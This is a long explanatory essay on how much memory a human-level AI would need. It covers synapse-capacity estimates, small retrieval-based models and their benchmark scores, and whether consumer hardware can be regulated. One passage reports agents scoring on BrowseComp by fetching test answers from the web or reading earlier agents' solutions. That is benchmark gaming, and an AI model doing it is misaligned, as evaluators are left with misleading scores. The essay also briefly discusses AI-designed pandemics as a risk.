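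The AI also needs memory for what it is currently doing. Byrnes thinks this would be small, because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons and the program could record a little about each, such as when it last fired. But even one byte per neuron would take 20 GB, which is twice his original figure for everything a person has learned and more than the 16 GB card he had in mind holds. A program that doesn't track individual neurons might need much less.

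As far as memory is concerned, the 2033 forecast is therefore safer than the 2023 one. Desktop computers that can hold 100 GB in memory are already on sale, and the later forecast is for only a fifth of human speed. The 2023 forecast can be right only if the original 10 GB estimate is about right or most of the content stays dormant. Byrnes made no claim about phones, which have less memory. On a flagship phone with 12 GB, 10 GB of content would leave little room for the operating system and apps, and 100 GB would fit only in flash.

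### Whether the estimate assumes its conclusion

The objection from hold_my_fish, that Byrnes assumed his conclusion, applies most directly to the 10 GB estimate. GPT-3 could not do a scientist's job. If the missing ability takes a great deal of memory, we can't estimate how much from GPT-3's size.

Byrnes asked for examples of what the missing information might be. hold_my_fish had none, but suggested that the brain might store its knowledge in a form that is ready to guide behavior and that might take up much more space. Byrnes answered that everything of this kind he could think of had a counterpart in AI models smaller than 1 GB.

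Byrnes made the same accusation in return. hold_my_fish had said that having a lot of capacity seemed to be important, which Byrnes thought took for granted that the brain has a lot of it. He compared the brain to a computer memory that uses six transistors per cell and stores every bit in three cells to guard against errors. Counting each transistor as a bit would overestimate that memory's capacity by a factor of 18, and counting synapses could overestimate the brain's capacity in the same way.

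The disagreement is about what makes people more capable than GPT-3. Byrnes thinks it is mostly the ability to go from "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". He attributes this ability to the brain's learning algorithm, which he thinks is fairly simple. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that the design of the brain has to fit in the human genome, which would take up less than 1 GB on a computer. With essentially that one design, people invented farming, science and computers.

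But a newborn has the whole genome and can't do science. People first spend twenty years learning, and some of what they learn is how to approach unfamiliar problems. That knowledge is also stored information, and the genome doesn't limit how much there is. Byrnes accepts that this argument must be partly right but thinks it is mostly wrong, and he chose not to explain why.

So hold_my_fish is right that the comparison with GPT-3 can't set an upper limit on how much a human-level AI has to store. But nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think the missing part is enormous. It would have to be about 10,000 times as large as everything Byrnes counted to bring the total to 100 TB.

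### A home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, has suggested that far less hardware would be enough. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that a superintelligence could probably get a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, to run human-level intelligence at human speed. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

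Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, and he suspects that the world is too complicated for an AI to get by on so little stored knowledge. He also thinks the chip is too slow to compensate by working things out again each time. Home computers in 1995 usually had 8 or 16 megabytes, less than 1/600 of 10 GB, so the memory objection applies to them too.

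The essay *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* points out that programmers have had desktop computers with about 8 megabytes and the speed of a 1970s supercomputer since the late 1990s without producing a human-level AI on one. This is weak evidence against a claim about what people might manage in a thousand years, but without an argument behind it, Yudkowsky's remark deserves little weight. Byrnes thinks it makes no practical difference whether a gaming PC is just enough or far more than enough, since regulators would face the same problem either way.

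### Regulating hardware that nobody can trace

If a gaming PC can run a dangerous human-level AI, rules for large data centers will not be enough. When Byrnes wrote his post, Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals. He concluded that if one of these cards can run a human-level AI, the technology will be impossible to govern without something like totalitarian surveillance.

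The amount of memory the AI needs makes a big difference to this argument. If it fits in 24 GB, those 130,000 cards could run 130,000 copies. If it needs 100 TB, each copy would take more than 4,000 connected cards, so there would be room for only about 30 copies, and each installation would be much easier to find than a PC in a bedroom.

Banning powerful personal computers would be very difficult. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* asks how weak a computer would have to be for people to be sure it could not run a dangerous AI. The essay says that a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, is almost certainly safe, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in it without compression. It doesn't reach a verdict on the Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap hobby computer with 4 GB, but expects that thousands of them connected together would be dangerous. Because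 people can link small computers, the essay proposes setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level believed to be dangerous. If that level is Byrnes's 10 GB, the limit would be at most 10 megabytes, and an ordinary phone with 8 GB has at least 800 times that much memory.

One commenter suggested to Byrnes that regulators could try to control training instead. He replied that a trained model would eventually leak, and that changing its goals with some further training would take much less computing power than building it from scratch. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a single gaming GPU will be enough even for training. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a model, and Byrnes thinks that knowing where all the giant data centers are would help governments only marginally. He does not defend the prediction about training in *Foom & Doom 1*.

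A commenter on that essay replied that the first versions of any new algorithm would be inefficient. The commenter expects that someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If so, governments that monitor large data centers would have some warning.

Another objection is that small systems matter little because larger ones will always be smarter. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data center can run a far more capable one, and its owners could use it to protect everyone else. Byrnes doubts that they would. He compares the situation to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thinks that governments should ban this research and that many intelligent people and powerful institutions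 could bring that about, but that most of them aren't trying. He also thinks that one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably create and release a new deadly virus, even if the AIs in data centers were smarter.

This is a good reason not to rely on the larger systems for protection, but it doesn't show that they would fail. A more capable AI might help detect an outbreak early or develop a vaccine quickly. Byrnes acknowledges that the outcome depends partly on whether attack is easier than defense, which we can't infer from how much memory an AI needs.

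## The view that a small model can reason and look up its facts

Some AI researchers think a model needs only the skills of reasoning and searching plus some basic knowledge, and can look up everything else in files or on the web. A phone's main memory would then have to hold only a small model, however much there is to know. Cannell and Byrnes disagree about how much an AI has to store, but both start from the contents of a human brain. These researchers think that is the wrong place to start, because a person who can look things up doesn't have to remember them.

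### A core of about a billion parameters

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* includes his 2025 description of it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he guessed that even one billion parameters could be enough. One billion parameters would take up half a gigabyte at 4 bits each. He expects that in 20 years a model of this size will be able to hold a productive conversation, recognize when it lacks a fact, and look it up.

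Karpathy argues that most text on the internet is junk, and he thinks large models use most of their parameters to memorize it. People, he says, are bad at memorizing, which forces them to look for general patterns. He would like to strip out the memorized material and keep what he calls "the algorithms for thought". In a July 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Karpathy wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, so developers need large models to rewrite the text before they can train good small ones. A phone could run the small model, but data centers would still have to produce it.

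Patel thought a billion parameters might be far too many. He said a recent open model with 20 billion parameters was much better than the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion, and he saw no reason for the trend to stop at a billion. Karpathy said today's models are so large because of the junk in their training data, but he thought a model should still need at least a billion parameters to do something interesting. He then conceded that the core might get a little smaller, but said that in practice it needs some knowledge of its own. Neither man had a measurement to support his number.

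OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a similar goal. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI* reports that his ideal is "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with every possible tool and a context (the text a model can take into account at one time) of a trillion tokens. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't about to release anything like this. At roughly four bytes per token, a trillion tokens is 4 TB of plain text, twice the capacity of the phone with the most flash storage.

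The case for separating facts from reasoning has since become stronger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) argues that developers keep fitting reasoning skills into fewer parameters but can't do the same with facts. It cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. At 4 bits per parameter, that is 500 GB, so storing facts in parameters takes a lot of memory.

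### How retrieval works

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG:

- Beforehand, a program splits a collection of documents into passages. A small neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program saves the vectors in an index.
- When the user asks a question, the same network turns it into a vector, and the program finds the closest ones in the index. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both.
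- The program reads the matching passages from flash storage or over the network and puts them in the prompt, next to the question.
- The model reads the whole prompt and writes an answer.

A search agent repeats this process. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop in which the model writes a short thought, then either sends a query to a search engine or opens a page it has found. It adds the result to its context and continues until it has enough information to answer.

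A phone or laptop would need about 15 GB to store the text of English Wikipedia for a model to search, though ordinary file compression might reduce that to about 5 GB. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) used a sample of 500,000 passages of 100 words each, about 2 percent of the encyclopedia. The full text is therefore about 25 million passages, or 2.5 billion words, and the estimate assumes six bytes per word.

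The index can be much bigger than the text. Pandey's vectors have 1,024 numbers each, so at four bytes per number, 25 million of them take about 100 GB. Qu and colleagues save space by storing one vector per page instead of one per passage. For Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles, that would be about 29 GB. Either version fits on a phone with 256 GB of flash, though the larger one would use much of it.

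Flash is slow, but retrieval reads very little from it. Five passages of 100 words are about 3 kilobytes, whereas a model that keeps its weights in flash may have to read gigabytes for every token. Qu and colleagues kept an index of about 32 million web pages on disk and could search it in about 0.15 seconds. They used a server, and a phone would probably be slower.

### Small models with search against large models without it

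SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions, each with one correct answer. In *Lucy*, Dao, Vu and colleagues (2025) gave web search to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which takes up less than 1 GB at 4 bits. It answered 78.3 percent correctly. Without search, OpenAI's o1 got 42.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.9 percent and GPT-4.5 62.5 percent. DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters scored 78.2 percent with the same kind of access as the small model, so size made little difference once a model could search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of the test, reports that leading models get nearly everything right when they can use tools.

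Looking up isolated facts works better than memorizing them. But finding one fact takes little reasoning, so this is almost no evidence about whether a small model can do a scientist's job.

A more controlled experiment varied model size, training and retrieval separately. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then let them retrieve five passages per question from stores of different sizes. They fitted this formula to the results on nine tests:

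L = P(N, D) − C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

L is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer, so lower is better. P is the value of L without retrieval, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and R is the number of tokens in the store. The other letters are constants. Because of the logarithm, each equal addition to the store helps less than the one before. In the typical case, one stored token per parameter gave 91 percent of the largest gain. For a model with a billion parameters, that is only about 4 GB of text.

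On seven of the nine tests, retrieval lowered L more for smaller models, as supporters of a small core would hope. But on most of the multiple-choice tests, it improved accuracy more for larger models. A passage can raise the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer without raising it above those of the wrong answers. These models had not been trained to search, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to a well-trained agent. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about research papers. Small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones when the answer was in the papers, but size still mattered for complex reasoning.

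### When both models can search

If a large model's main advantage over a small one is that it knows more facts, the two should perform about equally when both can search. Qu and colleagues' agent has 4 billion parameters and takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many search tasks and a program rewards correct answers. The table shows their comparison of the agent with larger models that also had tools.

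| Model | Parameters | GAIA | Xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteResearcher-4B | 4 billion | 71.3% | 78.0% | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30 billion | 70.9% | 75.0% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | undisclosed | 71.2% | 66.0% | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 (high) | undisclosed | 76.4% | 77.8% | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 63.5% | 71.0% | 67.6% | 40.8% |

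The small model matches or nearly matches the others on GAIA, a set of everyday research tasks with several steps, and on Xbench-DeepSearch, a similar test in Chinese. Two more small models do about as well. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports that its general model with 3 billion parameters scores 69.9 percent on GAIA, and *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports that its agent with 4 billion parameters beats some models with 30 billion.

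The small model falls well behind most of the others on BrowseComp, where the answers are very hard to find, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many academic fields. Its smaller context on BrowseComp may explain part of that gap. Humanity's Last Exam is closest to the standard of doing new science, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more than one and a half times as high on it as the small model.

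The gap on BrowseComp may already be closing. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) report a score of 61.6 percent for an agent with 9 billion parameters, against 59.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 52.0 percent for a Qwen model with 27 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, the 9-billion-parameter model takes up 4.5 GB. Neither of the two larger models is its maker's latest, though. Scores on these tests also need caution, because Pang and colleagues found agents retrieving the test answers from the web or reading how earlier agents had solved the same question. The team blocked the sites and searches that led to such pages, but other small agents' scores may include answers found this way.

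### Text that misleads the model

Pandey's results look much worse for small models. Pandey tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and gave four of them a passage containing the correct answer. With the passage, a model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered only 14.6 percent of the questions it couldn't answer unaided, or about 21 percent with more lenient marking. On questions it had answered correctly unaided, adding the passage made it get 41.6 percent wrong.

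The first of these numbers is probably too pessimistic. A passage counted as containing the answer if the right words appeared anywhere in it. Pandey searched only 2 percent of Wikipedia and still found such passages for 75.6 percent of the questions in a sample, so many of the matches were probably coincidences. For example, a passage might mention the right year but concern another event, and a model would be right to ignore it.

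The second number is more worrying, because it suggests that unhelpful text can make the model wrong on questions it would otherwise answer correctly. With ordinary search, which often returned the wrong passages, the 7-billion-parameter model did about 3 percentage points worse overall than with no search. But Pandey used models from 2024 without special training for retrieval. Results from the newer search agents, which have at most about 9 billion parameters, suggest that training can fix much of the problem.

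### Knowing what to look for

A model also has to know enough to write a useful query. Dao and colleagues saw Lucy fail on some questions because it lacked basic knowledge of the people or things in them, even though the answers were online. Thinking for longer didn't help, and the model often kept returning to the same wrong assumption. A related model with 4 billion parameters was better at correcting itself. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up only a little over 1 GB more than Lucy, so it fits easily on a phone.

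Karpathy accepts that the core must contain some knowledge. If a model has to look up everything, he told Patel, "you can't think in your head". He would keep a basic curriculum and remove the esoteric facts, but nobody has worked out how much memory the curriculum for a working scientist would need.

Looking up a useful fact is harder when nothing in the question points to it. A biologist who sees an odd result in yeast may remember a similar one in mice, but nothing in particular prompts a model that never learned about the mouse result to search for it. Searching by meaning helps, since descriptions of the two results may have similar vectors even if they share few words. People have this problem too. In Byrnes's example, Bob needed a hint before he remembered the drawing.

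### Facts that have to be used together

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge. People learn a technique from examples and only later apply it more widely, so removing the examples from a model might also remove the technique. He also cites Anthropic research in which larger models had more general concepts. A small model had a pattern for "dog", while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such concepts and they take many parameters, a small model will reason badly however well it looks up facts.

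Some expertise may also consist of thousands of facts that a person uses without noticing. Suppose a chemist's judgment about a reaction draws on 1,000 of them. Retrieving a 100-word passage for each would add about 130,000 tokens, enough to fill the 128,000-token context that Qu and colleagues used for most of their tests. At 0.15 seconds per search, running the searches one after another would take two and a half minutes. A model that had learned these facts in training could use all of them to write a single token.

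The scores on Humanity's Last Exam fit this objection, but they could also reflect weaker reasoning, and the test can't separate the two. A phone could avoid some of the problem by keeping several specialized models in flash and loading the one it needs, such as a chemistry model, as the engineer who made the 68 TB estimate suggested. This wouldn't help much with a question that combines several fields.

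### The cost of reading, and working offline

Retrieved text also takes up main memory. A language model saves intermediate results for every token in its context to avoid recalculating them. Qwen3-4B, the model Qu and colleagues built their agent from, saves 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 36 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is about 147 kilobytes per token. Five short passages need about 100 MB, which a phone can spare. A full context of 128,000 tokens needs about 19 GB, more than nine times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits and more than the entire main memory of a 12 GB phone. Altman's trillion tokens would need about 147,000 TB with this design, over a thousand times the 100 TB estimate for the brain.

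Developers can store these numbers in fewer bits or keep the context short. On BrowseComp, Qu and colleagues limited the context to 64,000 tokens and, when it filled up, had a model shorten each earlier step to one sentence. This saves memory, but the shortened steps may leave out a detail that turns out to matter later.

Reading retrieved text also takes time. A model with 4 billion parameters does about 8 billion operations per token, so reading 100,000 tokens requires about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A phone that sustained 10 trillion operations per second would need at least 80 seconds. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of research on how to divide resources in AI systems, argues that any comparison between retrieval and larger models should account for this time and computation, as well as the index and its storage.

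Most of the small agents' results also depend on an internet connection. Lucy and LiteResearcher-4B searched the live web through online services, so these small models relied on enormous indexes that belonged to someone else. Without a connection, a phone can search only what its owner has downloaded. Wikipedia would cover many ordinary questions, but a scientist also needs research papers and data. Pandey tested several search methods on the 2 percent sample of Wikipedia with 500 questions about obscure subjects, and none of them found a single answer. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, described in the 2026 review, retrieval from a store of 1.4 trillion tokens improved results. At four bytes per token, the text alone would take up 5.6 TB, which would fit on the laptop with the most storage but not on any current phone.

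## How much a synapse can store and how much people remember

Cannell assumes that a synapse can hold roughly 5 bits, while Byrnes's estimate of everything an adult has learned works out to 0.001 bits per synapse. Both could be right, because Cannell's number is how much a synapse can store and Byrnes's is how much people have actually stored. Measurements of how finely the brain adjusts its synapses agree with Cannell's number. Psychologists have tried to estimate the amount stored by testing what people remember. The synapse measurements give a total several hundred thousand times larger than the memory tests do, so how much memory a device needs depends heavily on which total it has to match.

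### Counting the sizes of a synapse

Most synapses that excite a neuron sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches (dendrites) through which the neuron receives signals. A synapse on a larger spine has a stronger effect, so spine size is a good guide to strength. A synapse with two possible sizes would hold 1 bit, and one with 26 would hold log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. To count the distinguishable sizes, researchers need to know the range of sizes and how much random variation makes similar sizes hard to tell apart.

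Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this variation using pairs of synapses that an axon, a neuron's output fiber, occasionally forms on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same signals, and the receiving neuron has responded to them in the same way. If this history determines strength, both should end up the same size, and any difference between them is noise.

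The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometer block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. The block contained 287 complete spines, including 10 suitable pairs, and two other rats supplied 7 more pairs. The paired spines were nearly identical in volume, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8.3 percent. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites had a coefficient of 39 percent and matched no better than spines chosen at random.

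The largest spines had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues divided this range into steps just wide enough for an ideal observer to tell neighboring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor 1.015 expresses the 69 percent threshold in standard deviations. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference. But an observer who is wrong 31 percent of the time can't recover all 4.7 bits. If every mistake lands on a neighboring size, the observer recovers about 3.5 bits.

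Neurons have a similar problem, because a pulse often reaches a synapse without releasing any of the chemical that carries the signal. If one pulse in ten releases it, averaging out this randomness to within 8.3 percent takes about 1,300 pulses, or 22 minutes at one pulse per second. A synapse can therefore keep a precise strength over the long term even though no single pulse can convey it precisely.

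### Later estimates

Some of the same researchers later revised the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the spines from the same block into bins instead of assuming that sizes fill the whole range evenly. Each bin was as wide as the typical mismatch between paired spines, which they put at 12 percent. The spines filled 24 bins. The team then applied Shannon's formula for entropy, the standard measure of information:

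H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of spines in bin i. The result was 4.1 bits per synapse, with a standard error of about 0.4. If the spines were spread evenly over the bins, the result would be 4.59 bits. The older method is also very sensitive to extreme values. Adding one unusually large spine from another study raises its count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

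The number of distinct spine sizes also varies with location and activity. Samavat (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)*, reported that spines in another layer of the hippocampus had only 10 distinct sizes, or 3 bits, even after stimulation had increased the number.

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published measurements from several mammals, including humans, and estimated that spine volume and surface area each contain 2 to 3 bits on average. They estimated 4 to 5 bits for spine length, but much of that may not be memory. The spine necks in Bartol and colleagues' pairs matched in diameter but not in length, so length probably doesn't record a synapse's past activity.

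If each synapse stores 2 to 4.7 bits, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 25 to 59 TB. This is less than the 100 TB that one byte per synapse would give, but still about 2,000 to 5,000 times the main memory of a 12 GB phone. The upper figure assumes that synapses throughout the human brain are as precise as those in one small part of a rat's brain.

None of these measurements show how much of the capacity holds learned information. A disk full of random numbers has the highest possible entropy but no useful content, and Karbowski and Urban's data suggest that synapses are similar. In the human hippocampus, the distributions of spine length and head diameter were almost the same from age 2 to age 71. A 71-year-old has learned far more than a toddler, so the spread of sizes can't measure how much someone knows.

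### Why networks recall less than their synapses could hold

A computer can read any stored bit directly, but a neuron responds to the combined input from thousands of synapses. The information in one synapse is therefore useful only if the network can recover it despite interference from everything else the synapses store. Theorists have calculated how much simplified networks can recall.

In a Willshaw network, introduced in 1969, every synapse is either off or on. To store a link between two patterns, such as a face and a name, a program turns on every synapse from an active input neuron to an active output neuron. When the face appears again, an output neuron fires if all its synapses from the active inputs are on. Each new pair turns on more synapses, until neurons that should stay silent also fire. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) gives the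 network's maximum as 0.69 bits per synapse, compared with the 1 bit an on-off switch can hold.

A Hopfield network, introduced in 1982, connects its neurons to one another and stores each memory as a pattern of activity that sustains itself. If the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, it settles into the complete one. The original version can recall about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, which is also 0.14 bits per synapse. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) reports that some better designs reach about 1 bit per synapse when the network is extremely large. For on-off synapses and patterns in which half the neurons are active, *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) cites a theoretical limit of 0.83 bits per synapse.

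Both of these classic networks fail if they keep adding memories. People keep learning for decades, and their synapses can't grow stronger without limit, so new memories must partly overwrite old ones. Barrett and van Rossum calculated how this overwriting limits the information a single neuron can store. Their model neuron receives a long series of patterns, and each pattern strengthens or weakens its synapses with certain probabilities. It then has to distinguish these patterns from new ones. The researchers searched for the probabilities that preserve the most information.

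On-off synapses stored at most about 0.11 bits each, and at that maximum the neuron remembered only the latest pattern. If few inputs are active in each pattern, as is probably true in the brain, memories fade more gradually but the total stored is several times lower. A neuron that links patterns to outputs, instead of just recognizing them, stores two to four times as much. Giving each synapse more possible sizes helps a neuron with many synapses, but the benefit is limited. Even synapses with no limit on their strength stored only about 0.11 bits each in the recognition task. The 26 sizes that Bartol and colleagues counted may therefore provide much less than 4.7 bits of usable memory per synapse.

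Dubreuil and colleagues studied whole networks of on-off synapses that change at random during learning. Networks shown each pattern only once stored less than those shown it many times. The standard formulas assume infinitely large networks, so they overestimate how much smaller ones can store. Networks of realistic size that were shown each pattern once reached only 20 to 40 percent of the predicted capacity.

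These limits apply to particular models, and the brain may use better methods. The models also store random patterns, while real experiences have a lot in common, and a system could use that overlap to save space. But any network that learns continually and recalls by adding up many inputs will have some version of these losses.

### Storing information by rewiring

In the classic models, learning changes the strength of synapses but not which neurons they connect. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, argue that the brain stores far more by growing and removing synapses. If a new synapse could connect a neuron to any of 10,000 others, its location could store up to log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that would be up to 166 TB, well above what their strengths could store.

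In their model, replaying a memory marks where a connection would be useful. Synapses in those places become permanent, while silent ones elsewhere disappear and new ones grow at random locations. After many rounds, most synapses are in useful places. In a small example, a network with 49 synapses works as well after losing 21 silent ones. Each of the remaining 28 then stores 1.75 times as much, but the whole network stores no more than before. The total increases only if the brain uses the freed synapses for something else.

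*Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* also finds that a sparsely connected network can store more per synapse than a fully connected one. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* cites estimates of 5 to 10 bits per synapse for location and strength together, then divides by ten to allow for redundancy, leaving about 1 bit. The factor of ten is a guess, but about 1 bit per synapse is plausible and would give a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses a usable capacity of about 12 TB.

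Rewiring therefore weakens the argument that the brain's usable capacity must be far below the 25 to 59 TB in its synapse sizes. But rewiring is slow and depends on repeated replay, so it can't account for memories that form in a moment. A computer that copied the wiring would have to store the address of each connection as well as its strength.

### Landauer's estimate of what people remember

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, used people's performance, rather than brain anatomy, to estimate how much information they must have stored. The methods in his 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, all gave totals of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. A phone's main memory could hold that many times over.

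One method used memory experiments by Landauer and others, described in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988). People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music. Minutes to days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Researchers often gave the same questions to people who had never seen the material, to find out how many answers a person could guess. The difference in scores can be converted into bits. For example, someone who goes from guessing among four options to knowing the answer has gained 2 bits. Landauer then divided the total number of bits by the time people spent studying.

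People remembered close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Someone who stored information at that rate for 16 hours a day would accumulate about 370 MB in 70 years, and forgetting would reduce that. Merkle thought the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Mollica and Piantadosi's *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition* describes another of Landauer's methods, which treats each remembered picture as a random code. A code of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values. If a person has stored 1,000 pictures, a new picture will match one of them by chance about 1,000/2ᵇ of the time. A person who wrongly recognizes a tenth of new pictures would therefore be storing about 13 bits for each old one. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture, and two later studies of picture memory gave results in the same range. He also used a dictionary to estimate how many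 words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each word.

These tests could miss much of what people remember. Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure how much people store when they learn a skill such as riding a bicycle. A recognition test also detects only the details needed to tell the old pictures from the new ones, so if the new ones look very different, it misses any finer details the person remembers. Other errors make the estimates too high. The people in these experiments were often trying to remember the material, which they would not do all day, and they may have forgotten a year later what they still knew after a few days.

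The tests also take for granted what people knew beforehand. A sentence is cheap to remember only because the reader already knows the language. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the size of that knowledge for English at 12.5 million bits, or about 1.6 MB:

- The forms of 40,000 words and idioms take 400,000 bits, at 10 bits each.
- Their meanings take 12 million bits. Each meaning is a position in a space with 300 dimensions, at 1 bit per dimension.
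- Word frequencies take 80,000 bits, speech sounds 750 and grammar about 700.

Their totals range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, and even the highest would add only about 4 percent to Landauer's estimate. But 300 bits can only place the word "accordion" among related words. They don't include what an accordion looks like, how it sounds, or how to play one.

Landauer titled a 1988 follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, making clear that he did not claim to have measured the capacity of the brain.

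### Ten bits per second of behavior

Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured the information in people's behavior rather than in their memory. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they concluded that behavior carries only about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

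If people could store information no faster than this, someone who never slept or forgot anything would store at most 2.8 GB in 70 years. That is more than 20 times Landauer's estimate, but it would still fit on a phone.

However, the calculation leaves out a lot of what the brain does. It counts which key the typist presses but not the control of each finger, the typist's posture, or the eye movements needed to read the page. A person riding a bicycle also needs information to make continual small corrections, most of which they don't consciously choose.

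Speed of action is also a poor guide to speed of learning. Someone who sits silently through a film can remember much of it for years, while a typist may remember almost nothing of a page they copied. The result is interesting evidence that deliberate thought is slow, but as a limit on memory it deserves less weight than Landauer's tests, which at least measured memory directly.

### Explaining the gap

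The table converts each estimate to a total for 10¹⁴ synapses. The last row works backward from Landauer's total.

| Estimate | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 59 TB |
| Entropy of sizes (Samavat and colleagues) | 4.1–4.6 | 51–57 TB |
| Spine volume or area (Karbowski and Urban) | 2–3 | 25–38 TB |
| Willshaw network at its best | 0.69 | 8.6 TB |
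| Original Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.7 TB |
| Neuron that learns continually, at its best (Barrett and van Rossum) | 0.11 | 1.4 TB |
| What people remember (Landauer) | 0.00001 | 125 MB |

The total falls by a factor of about 470,000 from top to bottom. The difficulty of recalling memories from a network that keeps learning could explain a factor of about 40 of that. That leaves a factor of about 10,000 between what such a network could recall and what people appear to remember.

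Part of the gap could be things people learn that Landauer's tests missed. Researchers could check this by measuring skills and perception in bits, as he did for words and pictures. But even if he missed 99 percent of what people learn, the true total would be 12.5 GB, close to Byrnes's original estimate. The total would reach 1.4 TB only if he missed more than 99.99 percent.

Redundancy, which Byrnes and AI_WAIFU both suggested, could explain more. The matched pairs that Bartol and colleagues found store the same information twice, but they made up only about 7 percent of the complete spines in the main block. Copies that are farther apart might be much more common. Experimenters could look for them by disabling more and more synapses in an animal and checking how quickly it loses a memory. If each bit has a thousand copies, the animal should still remember after losing a large share of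 its synapses.

Many synapses may also hold nothing the person learned. Chance affects how they grow, and Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* compared synapses in rats before and after training, which can help separate learned changes from the rest. It estimated that the entropy of one part of the hippocampus rose from 5.2 million bits to 42.1 million within ten minutes of training. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person would need about seven months to store the difference. Most of the increase is therefore unlikely to be a record of the training, since synapses can become more varied without storing more.

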